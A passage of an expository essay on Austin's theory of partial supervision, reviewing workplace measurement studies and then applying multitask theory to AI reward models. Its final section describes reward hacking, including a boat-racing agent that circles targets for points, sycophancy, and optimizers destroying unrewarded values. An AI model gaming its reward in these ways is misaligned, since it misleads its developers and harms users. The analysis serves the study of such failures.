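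At the airline with the fewest delays, mishandled bags and complaints, by contrast, field managers could not say how headquarters evaluated them. The airline had also introduced a "team delay" code for problems that involved more than one group, and this became its most common code for delays that the station could have prevented. The company gave up some detail about who had caused each delay, and in return employees spoke more openly about what had gone wrong.

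At another airline, a safety coordinator named Tom Dag made his own version of this rule. He told colleagues to attribute any delay to him, whoever had caused it. They then came to help because they no longer worried about being blamed.

The last of Austin and Gittell's stories is about Ted Derwa, a car company executive who was late for a flight to Frankfurt. He gave a baggage handler $20 in advance and said he would understand if the bags missed the plane. The handler chased the plane to the taxiway and got the bags on board. The story comes from company lore, not from the airline study, though other people confirmed parts of it. It is weak evidence because nobody would have kept telling it if the bags had stayed behind.

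Austin and Gittell think these people succeeded because they made themselves vulnerable. A manager who visibly gives up the means of catching cheats shows that she trusts her staff, and they want to deserve it. If she measures them strictly, she shows that she expects them to be selfish, and they begin to behave that way.

In Austin's 1996 model, the principal compares investing in measurement with investing in motivation as if the two were independent. If Austin and Gittell are right, the two are linked, because giving up a measure can itself raise *m*. The benefit would then depend on the firm's history, since a manager who never had a measure cannot make a gesture of giving it up.

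But the ordinary multitask theory can explain much of what happened at the airlines without assuming any change in motivation. Helping another group was valuable, but the blame system penalized it. The team delay removed that penalty. It measured individuals less precisely, but it gave each group more reason to care about whether the plane left on time, which is what passengers wanted. On this reading, the successful airline improved its incentives rather than giving them up.

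The airline had not stopped supervising either. One of its managers said he would hear about it if he did a bad job, so headquarters was still judging him, but without a formula. The airline may also have been able to take a relaxed approach because it was already doing well. Austin and Gittell admit that anecdotes can't settle the matter. They expect some people to take advantage of such trust, and they would still keep safeguards against theft and embezzlement.

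### Why the numbers don't give the problem away

In his fourteenth chapter, Austin gives part of the reason managers continue with partial supervision even though it can do so much harm. The principal faces an *inference problem*. She has to work out from what she can see whether her measures cover everything critical, and rising figures look much the same whether they do or not.

In the worked example, suppose one principal pays a bonus of 20 on interviews only, and another pays 20 on both interviews and referrals. The first principal's office does far more interviewing, 4.39 units against 2.45, but its customers are worse off than with no bonus, while the second office's customers are much better off. Anyone who judged the offices by interviews alone would choose the one that serves its customers worse.

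The early results can also mislead the principal. A small bonus on interviews does make customers better off, and if she asks them at that point, they will say so. She may reasonably conclude that a larger bonus would be better still. When the harm comes, the interview count will still be rising, and she can blame any drop in placements on a recession or a bad batch of vacancies.

To find out what is happening, she needs information that doesn't come from the measures she rewards. She could follow a few applicants herself from the interview to the job, or leave one office unmeasured for comparison. Both cost money, and she has little reason to spend it while she believes the system is working.

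### An honest mistake

Austin calls his first explanation for why dysfunction persists *earnest*. In it, the principal wants to serve the customer but believes she has full supervision when she has only partial supervision. Austin also blames certain habits of thought, including a "mystique" surrounding quantities.

One such habit is to treat an organization as a machine. Austin and Gittell, in Neely, quote a 1992 guide by the Software Productivity Consortium that compares software development to a heating system with a thermostat. Managers set a goal, measure the result and correct the difference. The guide says the system can fail if the required temperature is uncertain or the thermometer is inaccurate, and that both faults can be fixed. Austin's objection to the cockpit comparison also applies here, because employees, unlike the parts of a heating system, care what the figures show.

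Another habit is to answer every failure with more measurement. Austin describes an unimaginative principal who repeatedly gives in to a "standardization reflex" without ever considering an alternative or asking whether the job is suitable for measurement. A survey of managers at more than 70 companies, reported in Neely, found immense frustration with measurement systems despite the work put into them. Between 96 and 100 percent of each type of company wanted to improve theirs. This fits the earnest explanation, although a survey about the strengths and weaknesses of measurement systems was unlikely to find many people who wanted to abolish them.

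In the foreword to Austin's book, DeMarco and Lister recall thinking, as they read his thesis, that surely none of it applied to their own measurements, and then realizing that it did. Colleagues to whom they sent copies reacted in much the same way. This is a small piece of evidence, but these experienced people had apparently been making an honest mistake, which they recognized once it was explained.

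Austin's main evidence about what people believe comes from his interviews with eight experts on measuring software development. Seven agreed to be named: David Card, Tom DeMarco, Capers Jones, John Musa, Daniel Paulish, Lawrence Putnam and E. G. Tilford. The eighth appears as Expert X. The experts had 15 to 30 years of experience in software, and Austin estimated that no more than 20 other people in the world had similar standing in the subject.

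Several of the eight experts repeated the comparison between a manager and a pilot reading cockpit instruments. Jones compared managers to doctors who check a patient's blood pressure and pulse, and called some advice on measurement "malpractice". Some of the experts expected one system both to motivate people and to provide accurate information, which Austin thinks will usually fail. He was alarmed that expert advice itself seemed to contain the causes of failure. If leading experts could sincerely hold such views, an ordinary manager could too.

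### A convenient mistake

Austin does not think honest error can explain everything. That explanation becomes hard to believe when the same people repeatedly redesign a job, measure it, and see dysfunction. Some designers of measurement systems seem to continue even though they know their efforts are unlikely to work. His alternative, which he calls the *cynical* explanation, is that the people in charge know about the problem, or suspect it, but gain from the system anyway.

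This is possible because a principal is often someone else's agent. A department head who judges her staff by the number of interviews may have a boss who judges her by the same number. In the worked example, she might understand from Austin's model that the bonus of 20 on interviews makes customers worse off, and still want it because it produces the most interviews.

Austin and Gittell's airline study found such pressure at one airline, where a human resources manager said that headquarters judged a field manager by his numbers and not by how he got them. Field managers passed the pressure on to their staff, who told the researchers that the ultimate goal had become the "report card" and not the customer. These managers knew that the measures were distorting their work, but they had good personal reasons to keep the figures up. This doesn't show that the executives who designed the system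 knew it too.

People who sell measurement also gain from it. In his preface, Neely calls it a multi-million-dollar industry and reports that a single company had organized about 90 conferences on the subject since 1994, earning over $5 million in delegate fees. These figures show that some people have a reason to overlook measurement's failures, but an industry can also profit from something useful.

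Austin's interviews are less helpful for testing the cynical explanation. Experts can describe what they believe about measurement, but the test requires knowing what managers privately expected when they set their targets. People who had knowingly kept a harmful system would have little reason to admit it to a researcher.

The sample also limits what the interviews can show about honest mistakes. Austin estimated that he spoke to more than a quarter of the world's leading experts in this field, but they all worked on software, and people who have built their careers on measurement are likely to think better of it than most managers do.

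Austin makes fairly modest use of the interviews. In his preface, he says that they add detail and help to check his claims about current thinking, and that some of the experts disagree with him. Osterloh and Frey go further, citing the interviews as evidence that performance measurement is highly counterproductive for complex software work. The opinions of eight experts cannot establish this, especially since not all of them agreed with it.

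The two explanations also leave out imitation. Robert Behn, a lecturer on public management at Harvard, mocks public agencies' reasoning that measurement must be good because businesses do it and everyone knows that businesses are better managed. An agency head who thinks this way may never have asked whether her measures cover the work, and she may gain nothing from them except protection from criticism for not measuring.

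What would end a dysfunctional measurement system depends on why it persists. A manager who has made an honest mistake may change her system once someone shows her what is happening to her customers. If her promotion depends on the interview count, the same evidence would do little to change her behavior unless her superiors stopped judging her by it.

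## Evidence from workplaces

Researchers who want to test Austin's model face the same inference problem as the principal in it. They have to measure the unrewarded work themselves, ideally without the workers knowing, because workers who know they are being checked may stop neglecting that work.

The model predicts that under partial supervision the agent neglects the unrewarded tasks, and that a strong enough reward leaves the customer worse off than with no measurement. A researcher needs only a record of each task to test the first prediction. Testing the second also requires measuring what all the work together was worth to the customer, and few studies measure this.

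### Bonuses and defects in Chinese factories

The study closest to Austin's model took place in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) observed 126 workers who packed GPS attachments, fitted parts into clocks and did similar light jobs. The factories counted how much each worker produced. But they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and did not record who had made them, so a worker who hurried could expect to get away with mistakes. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced it to the worker who had made it.

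After several hours of ordinary work, half the workers received a letter offering them a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups then swapped. In one session, workers fitting clock parts could earn 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700 an hour. Across the sessions, the target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonuses added about 40 percent to base pay.

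Workers produced about 16 percent more with the bonus than with the thank-you letter alone, and their defect rate was about 72 percent higher. The effect depended on how the factory normally paid them. The table shows the change in output from before the letters and the share of possible mistakes that workers made.

| Usual pay | Output, letter only | Output, bonus | Defects before | Defects, letter only | Defects, bonus |
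|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +21.1% | +50.1% | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | +1.2% | +4.9% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

The results for workers on a flat wage fit Austin's first prediction well. These workers worked faster for the bonus and took less care. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised their defect rate by 97 percent, but the averages in the table rise by only a third. The estimate compares each worker with himself on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to a change from no defects to a few, and about a quarter of the recorded hours had no defects. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern without the logarithms, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

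The thank-you letter is interesting too. It raised the output of flat-wage workers by about a fifth, and their defect rate did not rise once the researchers compared each worker with himself. So these workers could produce more without making more mistakes. It was the bonus that gave them a reason to be careless. On Austin's map, the letter moved them outward along the best-mix path, and the bonus then bent their choices toward quantity. (They may have worked harder because the letter made them feel watched, rather than because it made them care more.)

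The piece-rate workers' output rose only a little, and their average defect rate hardly changed. Hong and colleagues suggest that they were already working close to their limits. In Austin's model, such workers can produce more only by neglecting something else, and the estimate for defects is too imprecise to rule out some neglect. They may also have cut corners long before the experiment, since they had always earned more for working faster. The two groups did different tasks, so comparing their defect rates can't show whether the piece-rate workers had done so.

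Each worker had the bonus for only about a day and probably expected it to be temporary. A permanent bonus might do more damage as workers learned which mistakes nobody notices, or less if customers complained and the factory began to trace defects.

### Published scores for nursing homes

Publishing a score can have much the same effect as paying for it. In April 2002, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, began publishing comparable quality scores for nursing homes, first in six states and later nationwide. One score was the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. Helping residents dress themselves can take staff longer than dressing them, but it keeps residents fitter and more confident.

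New quality scores for nursing homes covered only part of what matters in a home. Government inspectors check about 190 aspects of quality, and families could already look up the results but found them hard to compare. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that quality improved on the aspects the new scores covered and got worse on those they left out. Demand for places also began to respond to the scores, so the homes had a financial reason to care about them.

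Lu found no evidence that the homes spent less on staff and other resources that affect quality. This suggests distortion rather than a general cut in effort.

Nonprofit homes responded to this pressure as strongly as for-profit ones, although they don't exist to make money for their owners. *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion study by Lu, examined 5,434 homes, including 1,035 nonprofits. Because inspections took place at different times, Lu could compare homes inspected before and after the scores came out, in states that already had scores and states that did not. Nonprofit homes that got more of their revenue from donations were even more likely to do worse on the unreported aspects.

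This result counts against the idea that a sense of mission will protect unmeasured work. It is consistent with Austin's model, in which even a motivated agent distorts his effort if the reward is strong enough relative to his internal motivation. Nonprofit status is also a poor measure of how much staff care about the residents.

Besides neglect, another response to a published score is "cherry picking", which Lu (2023) described in testimony to the US Senate as medical providers choosing patients who will improve their results. A home that did this could raise its scores without improving anyone's care, much as Blau's interviewers raised their ratios by tearing up slips.

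### Paying doctors less by the service

If rewarding some tasks draws effort away from others, weakening the reward should bring some of that effort back. Most doctors in Quebec's traditional system earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. In 1999, the government let them choose a mixed system that paid a fixed amount per day and only part of the usual fee. Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, used surveys and administrative records to study how the mixed system changed doctors' work.

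The change made doctors spend 3.81 percent more time on each service and 7.9 percent more on teaching and administrative duties. Both results are in the direction Austin's model predicts. Dumont and colleagues describe the first only as a possible exchange of quantity for quality, because a longer appointment isn't necessarily a better one.

The effects are much smaller than those in the Chinese factories. One likely reason is that the reform reduced the fee without abolishing it, so doctors still had an incentive to provide more services. Doctors also know that patients and colleagues may notice careless work. The system was optional, so it probably appealed most to doctors who already wanted more time for teaching. It might have had less effect on the others.

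### When quality held up

Other studies have found little or no neglect. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed and list several field experiments in which paying for quantity did not reduce quality. Austin's model can explain such results in three ways.

The workers may have believed that somebody was watching the quality of their work. Two of the researchers, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had run an earlier experiment with quantity bonuses in one of the same Chinese factories. Managers could observe the quality of the work in that experiment, and workers did not trade quality for quantity. The windshield firm Lazear studied, which did well with piece rates, had a similar safeguard. A worker who installed a windshield badly had to replace it at his own cost, so his pay depended on quality as well as speed, which is close to full supervision.

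In an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter. This pattern suggests that people maintain the quality of the parts of their work that could affect their reputation, although a shorter report may still be a good one.

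Piece rates can lead workers to believe that their employer is monitoring quality. In some experiments, workers on piece rates did better work than workers on a flat wage, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, explain this with a model and a series of laboratory and field experiments. In their account, workers don't know how well the employer can monitor them. An employer who couldn't check quality would be unwise to pay by the piece, so workers who are offered a piece rate infer that the employer can check it. They then take more care as well as producing more.

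This effect cannot occur in Austin's model, because the agent knows exactly what the principal measures. The effect probably also depends on how much workers already know. In the Chinese factories, most workers were familiar with the usual inspections and had received similar bonuses in busy seasons, so they learned little about their employer from a new bonus. Workers elsewhere might lose their initial belief once enough of their mistakes had gone unnoticed.

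Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that US nursing homes responded strongly to an inspection in several core areas of care, but nearly all of the response disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. Even so, the inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better. A principal could therefore use such a rating to compare agents even if it exaggerated how well all of them normally worked.

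Another explanation is that the reward was too weak to change anything. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can You Get What You Pay For?*, studied groups of doctors whom a large American health insurer had begun to pay for their results on some measures of quality. They compared these groups' published results with those of a control group, on both rewarded and unrewarded measures, and found no major improvement and no notable disruption in care.

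This result hardly tests the multitask theory, because if the payments didn't noticeably improve the work they paid for, there was little reason for other work to suffer. The study is some evidence that modest payments may achieve nothing, but weaker evidence that larger ones would be safe.

Finally, the tasks may not compete much for effort, or one may help the other. In experiments in Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming the unrewarded outcomes that researchers measured. A child who learns to read better may do better in other subjects too. Opponents of such pay worried about its effect on curiosity and creative thinking, and results on measures of those might have been less reassuring.

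The same reward can also affect people differently. Roland Fryer and Richard Holden found that paying students for academic performance harmed unrewarded learning among low achievers but not among high achievers. Students are unusual agents because they benefit from studying even without pay. Still, an average over both groups could have hidden the harm to low achievers.

### Goodwill and the work nobody sees

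Whether delegatory management works depends partly on where motivated people direct their extra effort. Experiments on goodwill have produced conflicting results. Min-Taec Kim and Robert Slonim found that people paid a generous flat wage to enter data worked more accurately but did not change how much they entered. Their result supports Austin's case for delegation.

In *For love or money?*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy report a field experiment in which they secretly and accurately measured all the workers' effort. Workers who received a gift other than money worked harder on what the employer could see and put less effort into what she couldn't. When workers felt badly treated, they put less effort into both kinds of work.

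A worker who wants to thank his boss differs somewhat from Austin's internally motivated agent, who wants to satisfy the customer. The boss may never learn about careful work she can't observe, so it is a poor way to thank her. A manager who tries to motivate workers through generosity could therefore cause some distortion, even without a bonus. Austin's argument for delegation is stronger if the manager can get workers to care about the work itself.

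### A target for merged code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and measured progress by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before the company merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study that followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

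The company reached its target. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, AI tools came to write most of the code.

The target did not include careful review, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while automated review grew from about 19 to about 84 percent. The target also excluded the cost of the tools. Spending on the main one, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

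The developers kept up their effort in reviewing, although the result looks at first like what Austin would have predicted. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the number of reviewers grew by half. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so on these figures the number that received a substantive human review rose by about two thirds. Reviewing fell only relative to the amount of new code.

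The developers also don't seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the overall count. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

It is also unclear whether the target caused the change in reviewing. Output barely moved when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and continued to rise with heavier use. Because everyone in the company faced the target from the same date, He and colleagues do not estimate its separate effect. Late in the study, the company began to send some pull requests through automatic review and approval. Management made that decision, whereas in Austin's model the agent neglects the unmeasured task.

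Evidence from other organizations suggests that AI could have reduced reviewing even without a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public and commercial AI projects at 224 organizations, and finds that human review generally falls as signs of AI automation increase. These organizations probably did not all have a target like the software company's. The review rate for pull requests without traceable AI use stayed at about 80 percent. The rate for those with AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Part of the difference may therefore come from who uses AI most.

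The case therefore shows that a measured target can look like a complete success while changes in unmeasured work go unrecorded. It is weaker evidence that the target itself drew effort away from that work. A better test would compare the company with a similar one that adopted the same tools but set no target.

### Did the customer end up worse off?

Neglect alone doesn't establish Austin's stronger claim, since the bonus of 4 in the worked example reduced referrals and still helped the customer.

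The bonus in the Chinese factories probably had a similar effect. Hong and colleagues report that output still rose after they subtracted the defects. Workers on a flat wage averaged 89.4 units an hour with the letter alone and 117.1 with the bonus. If each unit could have only one defect, a rough calculation from the study's averages suggests they made about 1.6 more defects an hour. Each extra defect would have to cost as much as about 17 finished units to cancel the gain. For a product with five possible defects, like the alarm devices at one factory, the figure would be about 3.5.

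Some defects could harm customers. A faulty alarm could fail during a burglary, though a badly folded instruction sheet would hardly matter. The effect also depends on who counts as the customer. A wholesaler might welcome more clocks even if a few more were faulty, but someone who buys a single clock gains nothing directly from the factory's higher output and is slightly more likely to get a bad one.

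The factories' owners might not have gained either. They would have had to add about 40 percent to base pay for about 16 percent more output. The experiment didn't test whether this would be profitable.

Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell in the nursing homes, because nobody knew how much each aspect of care was worth. If the published scores covered the aspects that matter most to residents' health, moving effort toward those aspects may have been a good use of limited staff. In Quebec, the extra time for teaching could likewise be worth more or less than the services the doctors might otherwise have provided.

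The software company offers some fairly reassuring evidence about quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were not especially likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues point out that these are early signs, which may not reveal failures in use or code that becomes hard to maintain. They did not measure how much the extra code was worth to the company's customers.

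Profit comes closer to measuring total value. According to Hong and colleagues, Kathrin Manthei and Dirk Sliwka found in an experiment at a retail bank that objective performance measures raised profits, even though employees had several tasks. Austin's model allows for such cases. But profit can rise at the customer's expense, as it did for a time at Sears.

None of these studies shows total value falling below what it would have been without measurement, but none was well designed to detect such a fall. The Chinese factories offered each worker only one size of bonus, and they counted everyone's output even when they paid a flat wage, so there was no comparison with a workplace that measured nothing.

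A stronger test would raise the bonus in steps and compare each step with a group whose output nobody counted. Buyers who didn't know how the workers were paid could then say what they would pay for the goods. If Austin is right, a large enough bonus should push the value of an hour's work below that of the uncounted group, while the number of units keeps rising.

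## Reward models seen as partial supervision

Developers of AI systems also reward work that they can measure only in part. A *language model*, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Its developer wants to reward helpful answers, but nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, and people can't read every answer the model produces in training. She asks people to compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one, then uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers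 more common.

Researchers quoted in Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems* say that this method is important but that its inner workings remain poorly understood.

Some rewards don't need a reward model. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) mentions user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, small automatic checks that stand in for working code. Such measures only partly capture what people want, so a system can learn an unwanted strategy that scores well. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*.

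### Austin's parts in AI training

The parts of Austin's model have fairly natural counterparts here.

| Part of the model | At Blau's agency | In training a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Managers | Developer |
| Agent | Interviewers | Language model |
| Customer | Job seekers | People who use the answers |
| Measured dimension | Number of interviews | Qualities that raise the score, such as a clear layout |
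| Unmeasured critical dimension | Search for vacancies | Qualities the score misses, such as whether a cited source exists |

The raters who compare answers have no counterpart in Austin's model. They stand in for the customer, but they may see an answer for only a minute or two and don't have to rely on it. A rater might prefer a confident answer with tidy references without checking whether they are real, but a lawyer who copies them into a court filing will find out. If the raters can't see a quality, the reward model has no good way to learn it. Training on its scores is then partial supervision, even if the developer asked the raters to judge everything that matters.

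No supervision corresponds to using the language model as it was before reward training. Full supervision would need a score that gave the right weight to every critical quality. Whether supervision is partial depends more on which qualities affect the score, and by how much, than on the score being a single number. In Baker's model, a single measure that weighted both tasks correctly achieved the whole surplus.

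Raters' choices can also mislead the developer about what people want. Someone may prefer more savings only because of what she will buy with them later. A reward model that treats savings as her goal will reward saving for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one constructed example, that even a slight confusion between means and ends can produce severe misalignment.

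No prominent paper on AI rewards appears to cite Austin. The comparison rests instead on the multitask theory he shares with Holmstrom and Milgrom. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) both use Holmstrom and Milgrom's work to discuss the design of rewards. Manheim's guide to designing measures, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), also cites it. He thinks both people and machine-learning systems will exploit poorly designed measures.

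### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A contract that specified the agent's pay for every action in every possible situation would align him perfectly with the principal. Economists call this a *complete contingent contract* and have long accepted that people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't intend it to require delivery in a hurricane, or payment for rotten peas.

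Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons. Its designer can't think of every situation, it would cost too much to cover even those she can think of, and she doesn't know how to express some of what she wants in a form a machine can learn from. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

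A designer may also leave a reward incomplete on purpose, planning to revise it when she knows more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

A designer can apply this by noticing when a single task is really several. Someone who asks a robot to get coffee also wants it not to injure anyone on the way. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that she may have to reward speed less than she could, or leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the same advice about teachers and test scores.

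They also suggest rewarding a system for the wider results of its work, as a firm's owner benefits from everything that raises its profit. The reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network could depend on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. An offensive label might harm all three, even if nobody had thought to penalize it. But one label among millions has very little effect on advertising revenue, so the designer would be replacing a distorted measure with an extremely noisy one. She would still be measuring what is good for the company, which may differ from what is good for its users.

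### A reward that leaves out part of the world

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each. She can't change the world herself, so she gives a system a reward that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. The system starts from the world as it is and keeps changing it solely to increase the reward.

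Their example is a company that ranks posts for its users. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content, and the well-being of the community. Its utility is the sum of these four values, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of the values' squares at or below 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement takes some work, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the company rewards revenue and engagement.

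The table follows one possible path, with illustrative starting values, for a network that begins with plenty of variety and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising, as on Austin's choice path. But the outcome depends on the attributes' starting values. If all four began at 2, the users would have attention to spare, and utility would rise from 8 to 14.14 by the time the system finished. An incomplete reward can therefore help when resources are unused, just as a partial bonus can help when an employee has spare time.

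In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the world settles into a stable state under a system that optimizes a reward, every attribute the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower one of those attributes a little further and use the freed resources to raise the reward.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the attribute can go and how much it matters. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Whatever incomplete reward the human chose, the system will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible worlds at least that good is *compact*. Roughly, this means that nobody could keep changing the world in one direction forever without making it either impossible or worse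 than that level.

Suppose instead that each unit of the rewarded attribute adds 2 to utility, each unit of the omitted one adds 1, and both use the same resources. Replacing a unit of the omitted attribute with a unit of the rewarded one then gains 2 and loses 1, so the incomplete reward keeps helping indefinitely. The theorem excludes this case, and diminishing returns usually would too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility added by a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. They show that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that each additional unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

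The paper presents its ranking example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the example's formula can't produce unlimited harm. The theorem needs an attribute whose decline always frees more resources. Because the formula squares each attribute, pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The system would therefore stop lowering well-being at zero, with a utility of 14.14.

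The theorem differs from Austin's claim in two ways. Austin's customer can lose at most the full value of the agent's work, whereas in the theorem the world can become much worse than if the system had never existed. The theorem also allows an agent with no concern for the person it serves to do damage. In Austin's model, such an agent does no useful work on flat pay, so a bad measure cannot reduce the value of its work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system has no concern for the human either, but it starts in a world that already contains things she values, and it can destroy them.

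Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the system keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any increase in a suitably chosen reward is a real increase in utility. They expect it to remain hard to tell a system to preserve things that nobody has listed.

The other is for the human to check on the world at regular intervals and then change the reward or switch the system off. In the worst case this isn't enough, because the system could destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward before the human reacted. Her only completely safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to free up resources. She can then reward the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, and a small enough step is certain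 to help.

In the ranking example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for variety and well-being, so the company is right to reward the first two. It would be a mistake to keep that reward after all four attributes reached 5, where their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum of 20. In other examples, this procedure can stop before reaching the best state. Combining the two remedies fixes this. At each step, the human rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others constant.

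For this to work, the human has to see every attribute at each check and know how much each is worth, and the system mustn't change the world faster than she can react. Austin's principal can't see the unmeasured work in this way. An AI developer may be better placed, since she could have experts thoroughly examine a few hundred answers between rounds of training, even if she couldn't afford this for the millions used in training.

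### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

More recent work connects these ideas to multitask theory. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) discusses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model alongside economists' work on tasks that compete with or support each other. Wang and Huang go further and treat reward hacking as a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

Their agent divides a limited budget of computation among several qualities of its output. The evaluation covers some of these and misses the rest. For a quality that the principal values at *w* and the evaluation rewards at *r*, the agent acts as if the quality were worth

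*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*.

If the evaluation misses the quality, only (1 − *λ*)*w* is left. Here *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The rest, 1 − *λ*, is how far the agent has taken on the principal's own goal, so it resembles Austin's internal motivation.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each yields the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent has two units of effort. The evaluation rewards only the first quality, at its true value of 1.

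| *λ* | Effort on the rewarded quality | Effort on the other | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.55 |

Wang and Huang prove that the agent falls short of the ideal whenever *λ* is above 0 and the evaluation misses something. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of evaluation rather than a fault engineers can correct.

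But their proof compares the agent with the ideal, which is what they assume an agent with *λ* = 0 would do without any evaluation. Their agent always spends its whole budget, so a reward can only change how it divides its effort. This is the same case as the earlier employee whose total effort was fixed, for whom any partial bonus was harmful. The proof shows that rewards distort how the agent divides its effort, but it can't show that training leaves users worse off than the starting model would, because a real starting model may be far from the ideal.

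*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which considers several rewards combined into one, uses a similar standard. It counts a combination as hacked if the behavior that scores best is worse, by the true reward, than some alternative with a lower score. That alternative could come from a better way of training the system, so a hacked system might still be more useful than the starting model. The paper also treats hacking as a property of the combination, not of any single reward, which agrees with Baker's point that a set of measures can cover everything and still have the wrong weights.

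Wang and Huang also want to predict which qualities will suffer. For each quality, they divide the value the agent acts on by the true value, and call the result a *distortion index*. Developers can often inspect a reward model and calculate how much each quality changes the score, whereas an employer can rarely see how a measure responds to each part of a job. For example, if raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the score will give too much weight to pleasing people. The index would then predict *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

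This could be useful to a developer, but Wang and Huang overstate what the index predicts when they claim that a quality with a higher index receives more effort. Suppose one quality is worth 1 and earns a reward of 1, another is worth 4 and earns nothing, and *λ* is 0.5. The indexes are 1 and 0.5, but the agent acts as if the qualities were worth 1 and 2, so it puts more effort into the second. The second quality's lower index means only that it gets a smaller share of the effort than it should.

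They also describe wider evaluation and a better-motivated agent as complements, each making the other more valuable. In their own model, however, each seems to make the other less valuable. In the example, lowering *λ* from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 0.35 to the total value. If the evaluation rewarded both qualities correctly, lowering *λ* would add nothing, because the agent would divide its effort equally anyway. Full supervision likewise made trust unnecessary in Austin's model.

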